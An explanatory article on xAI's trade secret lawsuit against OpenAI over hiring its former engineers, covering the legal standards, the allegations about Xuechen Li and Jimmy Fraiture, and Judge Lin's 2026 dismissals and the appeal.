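# xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI over the hiring of its former employees

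## The lawsuit, the parties and the law it rests on

*X.AI Corp. v. OpenAI* (No. 3:25-cv-08133) is a trade secret lawsuit between two American artificial intelligence companies. xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the chatbot Grok, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 24 September 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025), xAI alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees to gain access to proprietary information, and had directed or encouraged them to steal it. OpenAI denied the allegations. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 with permission to refile and in June 2026 for good, both times because xAI had not alleged facts that plausibly showed wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. xAI appealed.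 The final dismissal came before the parties completed discovery, when each side can compel documents and testimony from the other, so no court has decided whether OpenAI received any of xAI's secrets.

### The parties and their history

The plaintiffs are X.AI Corp., a Nevada corporation based in Palo Alto, and its wholly owned subsidiary X.AI LLC. xAI (2025) described them this way in an earlier complaint against one of its former engineers. xAI later became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and by autumn 2026 it was called SpaceXAI. The defendants are OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit, and two Delaware companies, OpenAI Global and OpenAI OpCo. OpenAI (2025) confirmed those details in its answer, the document in which a defendant admits or denies each paragraph of the complaint.

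Musk co-founded OpenAI. In counterclaims against him in a different case, OpenAI (2025) dated its founding to December 2015 and gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform humans, benefits all humanity. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, Musk contributed $38 million. In early 2018 he proposed to take control of the organization, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into Tesla, his car company. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three other founders, refused, and Musk left the board that year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Musk founded xAI in 2023.

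The trade secret suit was one of several between Musk or his companies and OpenAI. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Altman, to stop the organization from restructuring as a for-profit business, as Courthouse News' *Elon Musk's xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2025) recounted. In February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered about $97.4 billion for OpenAI, which Altman turned down. That August, two of Musk's companies brought a competition suit against Apple and OpenAI. OpenAI countersued Musk for harassment in the for-profit case, according to Brittain's *Musk's xAI accuses rival OpenAI of stealing trade secrets*. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had brought the for-profit case too late.

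OpenAI's spokesperson called the trade secret suit "the latest chapter in Mr. Musk's ongoing harassment." The feud may well help explain why xAI sued, but it isn't evidence either way on whether any xAI file reached OpenAI.

### The secrets, the claims and the remedies

xAI's central allegation was that OpenAI picked out people who knew its technology and business plans and then induced them to break their duties of confidentiality. It concentrated on two engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, and on a senior finance executive whom it did not name. In its original complaint it described the secrets broadly, as Grok's source code (the program text that engineers write and edit) and its advantages in launching data centers.

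xAI was more specific in its first amended complaint, of October 2025. Beck Reed Riden, a Boston law firm that followed the case, set out the categories. One covered the code and architecture of Grok, along with xAI's methods of training the model, of fine-tuning it (further training on selected examples) and of tokenization, which means cutting text into the units that a model processes. Another covered the design of the chip clusters that run the finished model for users. xAI also claimed its methods of building data centers, down to cabling, power distribution and cooling, and a group of business records such as product plans, performance figures and supplier prices.

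The original complaint made three claims. The main one was misappropriation of trade secrets under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), which lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The second was intentional interference with prospective economic advantage, a California claim against someone who wrongfully disrupts a relationship the plaintiff expected to gain from. The third was under California's unfair competition law, section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which allows suits over business practices that break another law.

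xAI claimed damages. Under the DTSA a court can award the owner's losses and the other side's gains, or else a reasonable royalty, and can order a defendant to stop using a secret. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, it can add up to twice the damages as a punishment. The same statute allows a judge to make a plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees when the plaintiff sued in bad faith, and OpenAI later relied on that provision.

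### The course of the case

A defendant can file a motion to dismiss if it thinks that a complaint states no valid claim, even if every fact alleged in it is true. A judge who grants the motion may give the plaintiff leave to amend, which is permission to file a corrected complaint, or may dismiss with prejudice, which ends the case in that court. xAI filed three versions of its complaint before Lin dismissed the case with prejudice.

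- 28 August 2025: xAI sued Li in a separate case, according to Courthouse News.
- 2 September 2025: Lin ordered Li to hand over his devices and temporarily barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI or another competitor.
- 24 September 2025: xAI sued OpenAI.
- 2 October 2025: OpenAI filed its answer and its first motion to dismiss.
- Mid-October 2025: xAI filed its first amended complaint.
- 28 October 2025: Lin declared OpenAI's motion moot, since xAI had replaced the complaint that it attacked.
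- 30 January 2026: Lin told the parties that she was inclined to dismiss, as reported in Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*.
- 3 February 2026: xAI tried to change her mind at a hearing, according to Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*.
- 24 February 2026: Lin dismissed the case with leave to amend by 17 March but no leave to add claims, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026).
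- 9 March 2026: Lin refused xAI a six-month pause to investigate, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).
- Later in March 2026: xAI filed its second amended complaint.
- By 31 March 2026: OpenAI moved to dismiss again, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for dismissal of x.Ai's amended US claim* (2026).
- 15 June 2026: Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).
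- 13 July 2026: xAI gave notice of appeal and OpenAI asked for over $1 million in legal fees, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026).
- By 24 August 2026: xAI filed its opening brief in the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).
- 30 September 2026: Lin refused the fees, as reported by Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*. The appeal was then still pending.

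### Trade secrets and misappropriation

A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unlike a patent holder, the owner has no monopoly over it. A competitor may freely use the same method if it works the method out independently or learns it by taking apart a finished product. The law forbids only certain wrongful ways of getting the information and passing it on.

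xAI argued in its first amended complaint that it had taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets. It cited confidentiality agreements, restricted access to Grok's code, controls on cloud storage, monitoring for unusual downloads, and certificates in which departing staff confirm that they have returned or deleted company material. OpenAI disputed this in its answer, denying that xAI secured the personal phones its employees used for work and alleging that xAI kept sending company information to some of those phones after their owners had left. Lin based both of her dismissals on the other half of the claim, misappropriation, rather than on this dispute.

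The DTSA defines misappropriation in section 1839(5) of title 18 of the US Code. A person misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. Disclosing or using a secret without consent also counts if the person got it improperly, or knows or has reason to know that it came through someone who got it improperly or who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. Improper means include theft, bribery, breaking a duty of secrecy and inducing someone else to break one. A further provision covers secrets acquired by accident.

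Improperly acquiring a trade secret can be enough for liability, even without using or disclosing it. An employee who copies a file containing one in breach of a confidentiality agreement is liable from that moment, even if she never looks at it again. An employee who still has a file that was on her laptop for legitimate work is in a different position, because she did not acquire it improperly. Disputes about departing staff are often over which of these descriptions fits.

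The knowledge requirement protects people who receive a secret innocently, and it matters most to a company that hires from a rival. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) quotes the test from *Navigation Holdings v. Molavi*, a 2020 decision of the same federal district. When a defendant gets a secret from someone other than the owner, the plaintiff must allege facts showing that, before using or disclosing the information, the defendant knew or had reason to know both that it was a trade secret and that the person who supplied it had obtained it improperly or was breaching a duty by handing it over. A company has "reason to know" if the facts in front of it would have told a reasonable person, so the plaintiff doesn't need a confession but does have to say what those facts were. In *Carr v. AutoNation* (2018), which OpenAI also cited, a court threw out a claim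 because the plaintiff had not explained what would have alerted the defendant that another company's possession of a business plan was wrongful.

### How liability reaches the new employer

Suing a former employee who took a file is fairly simple, but suing the company that hired her takes an additional step, for which xAI pleaded three theories. Most of the case law cited here comes from OpenAI's motion, so OpenAI's lawyers chose those precedents.

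The most direct theory of liability is that the company acquired or used the secret. A company acts only through people, so in practice the plaintiff must show that someone acting for the company received or used the information with the knowledge the law requires.

Vicarious liability is the rule that an employer answers for what an employee does in the course of the job. It appeals to plaintiffs because they don't have to show that management knew anything. The rule doesn't cover people who have not yet started work, or who never do, because they are not employees. Two decisions from the same federal district show how it applies. In *Alert Enterprise v. Rana* (2023), the plaintiff alleged that a man had downloaded thousands of files, erased the evidence and still had the files when he joined a competitor. The court dismissed the claim against the competitor because nothing in the complaint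 supported an inference that he had taken, used or disclosed the secrets after he became its employee. In *Flexport v. Freightmate AI*, which Lin decided in July 2025, the plaintiff alleged that its former employee had kept stolen source code and was using it at his new company, and that the new company had launched a product with similar functions. Lin allowed the claim against the new company to proceed.

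Inducement is the theory that the hiring company itself encouraged or directed the theft of trade secrets. xAI alleged that OpenAI had "directed, instructed, financially rewarded, and/or otherwise encouraged" the two engineers and the finance executive to take its secrets. Such a claim can succeed even if the employee acts before joining, but it requires some fact about the company's own behavior. In *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co. v. Tarantino* (2020), another of OpenAI's precedents, the plaintiff said that a competitor had directed departing employees to take trade secrets. The court found no specific facts to support this claim. It observed that the employees could have taken the secrets without the competitor knowing, even if the competitor benefited later.

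Suppose that Ana, an engineer at a company called Firth, spends a year finding the settings at which its translation model trains fastest. Firth keeps the settings in a single password-protected file, and Ana has signed a promise not to take such material with her if she leaves. Marlow, a competitor, offers her a job, and she accepts.

If she leaves with only her skill and memory, nobody has misappropriated anything, though she still may not tell Marlow what the settings are. If she instead copies the file to a drive at home on her last evening, she has acquired a trade secret by breaking her duty of secrecy, and Firth can sue her even if she never opens the file again or mentions it to anyone. Firth has no claim against Marlow in that case, because Marlow hasn't asked for or received anything.

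Suppose that in her second week at Marlow, Ana emails her manager the file, which has Firth's name and the word "confidential" on its first page, and the manager loads the settings into Marlow's own training run. Marlow is liable for its own acquisition and use, because the manager acted for the company and had every reason to know where the file came from. If Ana had retyped the settings on a blank page and told the manager that she had worked them out over the weekend, Marlow would not have had reason to know they came from Firth. A detailed letter from Firth's lawyers could give it that reason, and Marlow would then be at risk for any use of the settings after reading the letter.

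Marlow can also be liable without the manager's involvement. Ana might keep the file to herself, open it at her desk and use the settings to train Marlow's model. She is doing the work that Marlow pays her for, so Marlow is vicariously liable for her use of the file even if no one else there knows about it. The same reasoning would make Marlow liable in the case of the retyped page. Marlow would not be vicariously liable if she had copied the file while she was still at Firth and done nothing with it afterwards.

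Inducement can occur before Ana resigns. Suppose Marlow's recruiter writes to her in the preceding weeks that the offer will double if she brings the settings. She copies the file, Firth catches her, and Marlow withdraws the offer. Firth can argue that Marlow is responsible for a theft it asked for, even though Ana never works there and Marlow never receives the file. If there were no such message, only two phone calls in the week of the copying and a generous salary, Firth might still suspect that someone at Marlow asked for the file. Whether it could sue on that suspicion depends on the rules about what a complaint must contain.

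### The plausibility standard

On a motion to dismiss, the judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. For decades federal courts let almost any complaint past this stage. The Supreme Court set a stricter standard in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), where customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing not to compete in one another's territories. The customers could show that the companies had stayed out of those territories, but the Court held that this parallel behavior was not enough, because each company might have had its own commercial reasons for it. Two years later, in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, the Court confirmed that the standard applies to all federal civil cases. A complaint must state facts that make wrongdoing plausible, not merely possible, and the judge disregards a bare assertion that the defendant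 broke the law.

OpenAI drew several rules from these decisions. Facts that are merely consistent with guilt are not enough when a lawful explanation is more likely. The plaintiff's facts must also create a reasonable expectation that discovery will turn up evidence. A plaintiff may allege something "on information and belief," meaning without first-hand knowledge, but only if some facts make the belief plausible. OpenAI cited *CleanFish v. Sims* (2020), in which the plaintiff alleged that suppliers had been in continuous contact with its employee while he still worked for it. The court held that the contacts were consistent with an innocent explanation and did not show that the suppliers knew of any theft.

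The standard can be hard for the owner of a secret to meet, because evidence of what a competitor did with a file is usually on the competitor's computers, which the owner cannot search before discovery. xAI made this complaint on appeal, saying that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar for pleading trade secret claims," according to MLex. But there is a good reason to have some bar. In discovery between two AI developers, each side's lawyers and experts would examine the other's code and internal messages, and a company that could force this on a rival merely by losing staff to it would have a strong incentive to sue. *Flexport* suggests that the standard can be met, at least where the competitor has released something that an outsider can compare with the stolen material. xAI's objection is stronger for secrets about how to train a model or cool a data center, which leave fewer traces of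 that kind.

A court that dismisses a case on this ground has found only that the complaint was inadequate, not that the defendant did nothing wrong.

### California's rule on changing jobs

Engineers in California commonly move between competitors, and a judge's sense of what is ordinary partly shapes what she finds plausible. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code makes most agreements not to compete void, so an employer generally cannot stop a departing engineer from immediately joining a direct rival. OpenAI relied on this mobility in its answer, pointing out that xAI's own founding team had come from competitors, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

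Courts in many other states limit that freedom with the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. An employer can argue that someone who knows its secrets will inevitably use them in a sufficiently similar new job, and can ask a court to intervene before she has disclosed anything. California rejects the doctrine. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explained that a state appeals court refused to adopt it in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), reasoning that it would retroactively turn an ordinary employment agreement into a promise not to compete. The same article cited *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010) for the related rule that possessing a trade secret without using it is not misappropriation.

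xAI's main claim was federal, but these state rules still matter because federal courts in California have followed the same approach in DTSA cases. In *Carl Zeiss Meditec v. Topcon* (2019), for example, the court held that hiring people who allegedly knew a competitor's secrets does not by itself show misappropriation. The DTSA also bars courts from issuing an order that prevents someone from taking a job, and any conditions a court sets on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

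A plaintiff must therefore identify something that one of its former employees, or the rival that hired them, did with the information. It cannot argue that the rival must have its secrets just because eight people who knew them now work there in similar roles.

### Why the state-law claims depended on the federal one

xAI's other two claims might look like a reserve in case the first one failed. California's own trade secret statute, the California Uniform Trade Secrets Act, largely prevents them from serving that purpose. It makes itself the only civil remedy under state law for the misappropriation of trade secrets, and displaces other state claims that rest on the same core of facts. Otherwise a plaintiff who could not prove, say, that the defendant knew a document was stolen could call the same conduct "interference" or "unfair competition" and avoid the requirement. According to the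 decisions that OpenAI cited, displacement applies even when the plaintiff has not sued under the California act at all, as xAI had not. The act has no such effect on a federal claim, since a state legislature cannot displace an act of Congress.

Courts test for displacement by removing the trade secret facts from the complaint and asking whether a valid claim is left. In the invented example, suppose Marlow had also falsely told Firth's customers that Firth was about to go bankrupt. A claim over that lie would survive because it doesn't depend on the file, but a claim that Marlow competed unfairly by using the file would be displaced.

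OpenAI argued that this exercise left nothing of xAI's state claims. The interference claim alleged only one wrongful act, a violation of the DTSA through what xAI called the targeted poaching of its confidential information, and the unfair competition claim named the same violation as the unlawful practice. The interference claim no longer seems to have been part of the case by the February 2026 ruling. *Judge Dismisses xAI's Employee Poaching, Trade Secrets Claims Against OpenAI* (Mealey's, 2026) described the amended complaint as resting on the DTSA and unfair competition law alone. The Daily Journal reported that Lin dismissed the unfair competition claim because it relied on the failed misappropriation claim.

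## Device records and admissions about two engineers

xAI's most detailed evidence concerned two of its engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture. It alleged that both copied source code to their own equipment in the last week of July 2025, six days apart, while they were arranging to move to OpenAI. For Li it also had a handwritten admission.

### What xAI alleged about Li

Li earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 2024 and joined xAI that February as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped develop and train Grok. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against him, his work gave him access to components from every part of the company's technology.

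xAI paid Li partly in shares, and in the summer of 2025 it arranged for him to sell some of them. The first sale, in June, brought him more than $4.7 million. He then asked to sell more, and xAI arranged a second sale for $2.2 million, which it says it did to keep him. He received that money on 25 July. xAI alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled the same day. In its later suit against OpenAI, xAI said the files included its source code, which Li had uploaded to a personal cloud account and then downloaded to his own laptop. The upload covered xAI's entire code base, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

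xAI also alleged that Li tried to hide the copying. He deleted his browser history and system logs, it said, and renamed and compressed the files before uploading them. Compressing files is an ordinary way to speed up a large upload, but the deleted logs are harder to explain innocently. Li resigned on 28 July, having accepted a job at OpenAI that was to start on 19 August. On his last day, 1 August, he signed a certificate stating that he had searched for xAI's documents and returned them all.

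xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software that watches for data leaving the company. It wrote to Li the same day, demanding the files back and asking him to state whether he had disclosed or used any of them. Li hired a criminal defense lawyer and met xAI's lawyers on 14 and 15 August. At those meetings, xAI alleged, he admitted that he had taken the files intentionally and covered his tracks, and he put the admissions in a handwritten statement.

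For a few days the two sides tried to settle the matter privately. On 18 August Li signed an authorization that let forensic specialists copy his devices and accounts, and xAI held off suing. xAI then found that he had not supplied the password for the account holding the uploaded files. He had changed it on 11 August, after receiving xAI's letter. The specialists also found accounts he had not listed, some of which contained xAI material. Li's lawyer replied that Li did not remember the password or the other accounts.

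xAI emphasized the share sale because it suggests that Li waited for his money before taking the files. That may be right, though an engineer who planned to resign would have had the same reason to wait even if he meant to take nothing. The sale is evidence about Li's timing, and it has no bearing on what OpenAI knew.

### The separate suit against Li

xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025 in the same federal court, and that case also went to Judge Lin. It claimed that he had broken his confidentiality agreement and the certificate he signed on leaving, misappropriated trade secrets under the DTSA, committed fraud, and violated a California law against taking computer data without permission. The DTSA claim was simpler than the one xAI later brought against OpenAI, because the defendant was the person who had allegedly copied the files. In setting out the facts, xAI described what OpenAI could do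 with the material, such as saving billions of dollars in research, and did not describe anything that OpenAI had done with it.

A criminal investigation was already under way when xAI sued. The day before, FBI agents searched Li and his home, car and hotel room, according to his court filings as summarized in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. They took three phones, several computers, notebooks and a flash drive, and the authorities told him he was the subject of the investigation. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime that carries up to ten years in prison for each count, so Li had good reason to invoke the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves.

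A temporary restraining order is an emergency measure that keeps things as they are until a court can fully hear both sides. At a hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer conceded that Lin would issue one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The lawyer objected to terms that might force Li to incriminate himself or that required access to electronics Li no longer had. Lin signed the order that day.

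The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to surrender his personal devices and online accounts, for up to 14 days, so that xAI's files could be removed. He also had to list every place where he had kept confidential information and help recover any password he said he had forgotten. Judge Lin barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with anyone at those companies, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files. Because the restriction on his work depended on the files and not on what he knew, it stayed within the DTSA's limits on such orders.

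Lin thought the bans on AI work and on using the files did not raise a self-incrimination problem, but the demands for passwords, written statements and testimony might. Li then refused to answer many of xAI's questions, particularly about where he had stored the files and who might have received them. On 9 September Lin ruled that he had to attend questioning under oath but could invoke the Fifth Amendment question by question. Beck Reed Riden reported that she also let xAI start seeking evidence from third parties immediately. The hearing on a longer-lasting order moved from October to 2 December.

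The court followed the restraining order with a preliminary injunction in January 2026, which normally lasts until a case is decided. Neither order settled whether Li was liable.

In a civil case, a judge or jury can sometimes hold a person's silence against him, and Beck Reed Riden expected xAI to ask for that. It's much less obvious that Li's silence should count against OpenAI, which had no control over it. But his silence still mattered to the case against OpenAI, because he was the person best placed to say whether anyone else had received the files, and that was one of the subjects he declined to answer questions about.

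xAI attached the restraining order to its amended complaint against OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden thought that this strengthened the complaint, since Lin had already found enough evidence against Li to act on. The finding was useful on the question of theft. It had little value beyond that, because OpenAI was not a party to the Li case and Lin had no reason there to consider what OpenAI had done.

### What xAI alleged about Fraiture

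xAI alleged that Fraiture accepted an offer from OpenAI and then, on 31 July 2025, sent source code and other confidential material from his xAI laptop to a personal device. He used AirDrop, an Apple feature that transfers files wirelessly between devices that are close together. Courthouse News Service reported that the files included a recording of a meeting at which Musk discussed xAI's plans, its product roadmap and its commercial contracts. xAI said that Fraiture was not open with it about what he had copied.

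According to OpenAI's summary of the original complaint, xAI alleged that he kept the code "for at least a few weeks" and, on information and belief, deleted it while on garden leave, a notice period during which an employee stays on the payroll but away from work. He started at OpenAI on 2 September.

The deletion could help xAI's case by suggesting that Fraiture knew he should not have had the files. But if it happened when xAI said it did, he no longer had that copy when he started at OpenAI, and OpenAI argued that he could not have used there what he did not possess. That argument is not conclusive, because someone can make a second copy before deleting the first, or study a file for several weeks and remember its contents. Using a remembered secret can be misappropriation too. However, xAI would have had to allege that one of these things had happened, and as OpenAI pointed out, it had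 not alleged that Fraiture still held any of its secrets when he arrived.

### Whether xAI guarded its secrets

A company that was careless with its information has no trade secret claim, even if the theft is well documented. xAI listed more precautions in its suit against Li than in its case against OpenAI. It ran background checks on people with access to its data, trained them in handling it and tested them afterwards. It encrypted the disks of company devices. It used a security framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as its baseline, and it met SOC 2 Type II, a standard under which outside auditors check that a company's security controls work over a period of time. Its confidentiality agreement let it inspect a departing employee's personal systems to confirm that company material was gone.

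OpenAI's criticism of how xAI handled personal phones centered on messaging apps that OpenAI said xAI had its staff use for work. The February 2026 ruling lends this some support, since it covered two other former employees who had admitted keeping xAI work chats on their personal devices. The xAI certificate that Li signed also provided for the possibility that staff had used a personal computer or email system for confidential information, telling those who were leaving to give xAI a copy and then delete it. OpenAI could call that clause an admission that company information was scattered across private devices, though xAI could defend it as a sensible precaution against that.

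The two companies were largely describing different information. Work chats on private phones are a problem for secrets discussed in them, possibly including product plans or prices. They have little bearing on source code that xAI kept on company systems, with restricted access and software to watch for copying. The law requires reasonable measures, and a company can take them and still have a file stolen. xAI's monitoring did catch Li, but only 17 days after the alleged upload and ten days after he had left.

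OpenAI said that before the suit, its lawyers repeatedly asked xAI's lawyers what information was missing, so that OpenAI could check whether it had received any and deal with it if so. By OpenAI's account, xAI never answered, and after suing it did not ask for a restraining order against OpenAI. xAI may have been reluctant to describe its secrets to a competitor's lawyers. But if OpenAI's account is accurate, xAI passed up a simple way to strengthen its position. With a detailed reply, OpenAI would have known what to look for and would have found it much harder to say later that it had no reason to know where such material came from.

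Lin did not rule on any of this.

### How far the records reach

Monitoring logs can show which files left a laptop, when, and whose laptop it was. An admission can provide evidence of intent, which logs don't record. Together they could give xAI a strong case that Li took its files, if the handwritten statement is as xAI describes it.

Once a file is in a private account, the logs are no longer useful. Later evidence has to come from the account's access history, the person's other devices and, if the file reaches them, the new employer's systems. xAI traced Li's alleged copy from the cloud account to his personal laptop but did not allege a transfer from there to OpenAI. OpenAI denied that there was one, saying that it had not asked Li to download the code and that he neither sent it the code nor mentioned having it.

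The admissions that xAI listed do not fill this gap. In its letter of 11 August, xAI asked Li directly whether he had disclosed or used anything, but by its description of the meetings that followed, he admitted only that he took the files and hid having done so. This doesn't prove that he shared nothing. Li had a criminal lawyer with him and may have admitted only what the logs already showed, and xAI said that he had kept the company from accessing the most important account.

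The quality of the evidence about Li and Fraiture also mattered less in the OpenAI case than one might expect. Lin had to take xAI's facts as true at this stage, so a well-founded allegation of copying would have served xAI as well as the logs and confession did, but xAI lacked an allegation about what happened after the copying.

Li never worked for OpenAI, which offered him a job and later withdrew the offer. OpenAI therefore could not be vicariously liable for what he did, and xAI could hold it liable for his conduct only by showing that OpenAI itself had received the code or encouraged him to take it. xAI separately alleged, on information and belief, that Li had disclosed secrets in a job interview before he uploaded the code.

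Beck Reed Riden pointed out that xAI's early success against Li may have hurt its case against OpenAI. The restraining order kept Li out of generative AI work at OpenAI, so xAI could not argue that he had used the files there. It is unclear from the firm's posts whether OpenAI withdrew its offer before or after the order. If it was before, the order did not hurt xAI's case. Either way, xAI could hardly have left its code with Li in the hope of a better claim later.

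### From possession to use

Fraiture did go to work for OpenAI, so the question was whether his conduct there could make the company liable. If he sent the files to his own device in breach of his duties, he was liable himself, but he was still an xAI employee at the time. OpenAI would be vicariously liable only if he did something further with the files in the course of his work there after 2 September, beyond still having a copy on an old phone.

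OpenAI contrasted *Alert Enterprise v. Rana* with *Flexport v. Freightmate AI* to show where courts draw this line. The table compares the allegations in those two cases with those about Fraiture, using OpenAI's account of each.

| | *Alert Enterprise* (2023) | *Flexport* (2025) | Fraiture |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the employee took | Thousands of files | Source code | Source code and other confidential material |
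| Whether he still had it at the new company | Yes, he had returned nothing before starting | Yes | No, he deleted it on garden leave |
| Signs of use there | None that the court found adequate | A product with similar functions, launched unusually fast | None |
| Claim against the new company | Dismissed | Went ahead | Dismissed in February 2026 |

*Alert Enterprise* is the harder precedent for xAI to overcome, because its facts were worse for the competitor. The plaintiff alleged that its employee had met the competitor's chief executive several times before resigning and had conspired with him to take the files. The competitor said that none of the files were on its systems, but it would not confirm that it had screened or investigated its new employee. According to OpenAI, the court still dismissed the claim and rejected as conclusory the argument that the employee had been acting as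 the competitor's agent all along.

The employees in both cases had allegedly kept their files, so that can't explain the difference between *Flexport* and *Alert Enterprise*. The likelier explanation is that Freightmate had released a product. The plaintiff also alleged that Freightmate was launching products and building partnerships at "incredible" speed, but a plaintiff could say that of almost any successful competitor.

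xAI pointed to no such product in Fraiture's case. Since *Flexport* was Lin's own decision, she was evidently willing to let a claim of this kind proceed when the plaintiff could indicate some use.

### What Lin found in February 2026

Lin was ruling on the amended complaint of October 2025, which Beck Reed Riden described as considerably stronger than the original. The firm wrote that xAI now alleged that Li had opened his cloud accounts from OpenAI's network, that Fraiture had joined a team doing similar work, and that OpenAI had built xAI's methods into its own training systems. That account is hard to reconcile with the ruling, in which Lin found no allegation that either man had used the secrets at OpenAI. The firm itself later wrote that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the secrets or incorporated them, so Lin's reading of the complaint is the safer one to rely on.

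*Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes Lin's reasoning about Fraiture. She accepted that he had allegedly copied the source code about a month before he started at OpenAI, and presumed that his new role was similar to his old one. She concluded that this was "not enough to allow a reasonable inference" that he had used the secrets there. Otherwise, she reasoned, a company could face a lawsuit each time it hired someone who had secretly taken files when leaving their last job, even if the company did not know beforehand or approve afterwards and nothing suggested that the person had used them.

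An owner whose secrets have reached a competitor still has a remedy against the employee, and a suit against the employee can produce evidence about the employer that the owner could not see from outside. In the Li case, xAI had a court order for his devices and permission to seek evidence from third parties. The criminal investigation made this process slower and less productive than usual because Li could decline to answer questions.

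Lin wrote that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees," according to Courthouse News Service, but that OpenAI was the only defendant in the case before her. She didn't name the two in that sentence, though they are most likely Li and Fraiture, the two whom xAI accused of taking source code. She did not find that they had behaved properly, or that anyone was liable. xAI remained free to continue its suit against Li and to consider a claim against Fraiture, who was not a defendant in either case.

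Before the ruling, Beck Reed Riden expected a criminal conviction of Li to transform the case against OpenAI by establishing that someone had stolen xAI's secrets. The February decision makes that doubtful, because Lin assumed the theft for the purposes of the motion and still ruled against xAI. A conviction would have helped xAI against OpenAI only if the prosecution also found that the code had been transferred to OpenAI or that someone who worked there had asked for it.

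## Recruiter messages, a shared link and job offers

Li and Fraiture allegedly copied xAI's files while xAI still employed them, so xAI had to connect OpenAI to the copying. It relied mainly on their dealings with an OpenAI recruiter, Tifa Chen, and on the jobs OpenAI offered them. xAI did not quote any message in which Chen or anyone else at OpenAI asked for a file. It wanted the court to infer a request from the timing of the contacts, the use of an encrypted app and the amount of pay offered.

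### The sequence in July 2025

OpenAI admitted the main recruiting contacts and both job offers in its answer but denied that they were improper. The recruiting dates in the table come from those admissions, except for the date of the link. That date and the dates of the copying come from xAI's allegations.

| | Li | Fraiture |
|---|---|---|
| In contact with Chen | By 17 July | By 17 July |
| Last known step before the offer | 24 July, link to an online folder | 24 July, scheduled visit to OpenAI |
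| Alleged copying | 25 July | 31 July |
| OpenAI's offer | 28 July | 29 July |
| Acceptance | By 1 August | By 30 July |
| Start at OpenAI | Never | 2 September |

The sequence of events is more suggestive in Li's case. On 24 July Chen told him over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, that she was sending him a link. xAI described it, on information and belief, as a link to "a cloud storage location." xAI alleged that the next day Li uploaded its source code to a personal cloud account. Chen then sent a short message, which xAI read as "no way!", and the two had more conversations. OpenAI sent its offer on 28 July, and Li resigned from xAI the same day.

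xAI had an explanation for why the offer came when it did. According to OpenAI's summary of the original complaint, xAI alleged that OpenAI was "unsatisfied" with an interview presentation Li gave on 13 July and then "strung Li along" for more than a week. Only after he had taken the code, in this account, did OpenAI offer him the job. OpenAI denied all of this, including that Li gave any such presentation.

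OpenAI's filings are not quite consistent about the order of events. In both its motion and its answer, OpenAI says xAI alleges that Li downloaded the code after accepting OpenAI's offer. But OpenAI admitted sending the offer on 28 July, three days after the alleged upload. If both dates are right, Li copied the code before he had an offer, and xAI's theory depends on that order.

Chen sent Fraiture a calendar invitation to talk about a job, and the two sometimes communicated over Signal. Fraiture signed a nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI for his office visit, which OpenAI called a standard part of its interviews. He accepted the offer by 30 July and allegedly copied xAI's files on 31 July. OpenAI's summary of xAI's account of his recruitment included no comparable link.

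### What xAI inferred

xAI alleged that OpenAI had enticed the two engineers with "significant compensation" to take the code, according to Bloomberg Law's summary. It pleaded that OpenAI had directed, rewarded "and/or" encouraged them, which are quite different acts. An instruction comes before the copying, whereas a reward can come afterwards and requires the company to know what the employee has done. xAI did not commit to one of these, probably because it did not know which, if any, had occurred.

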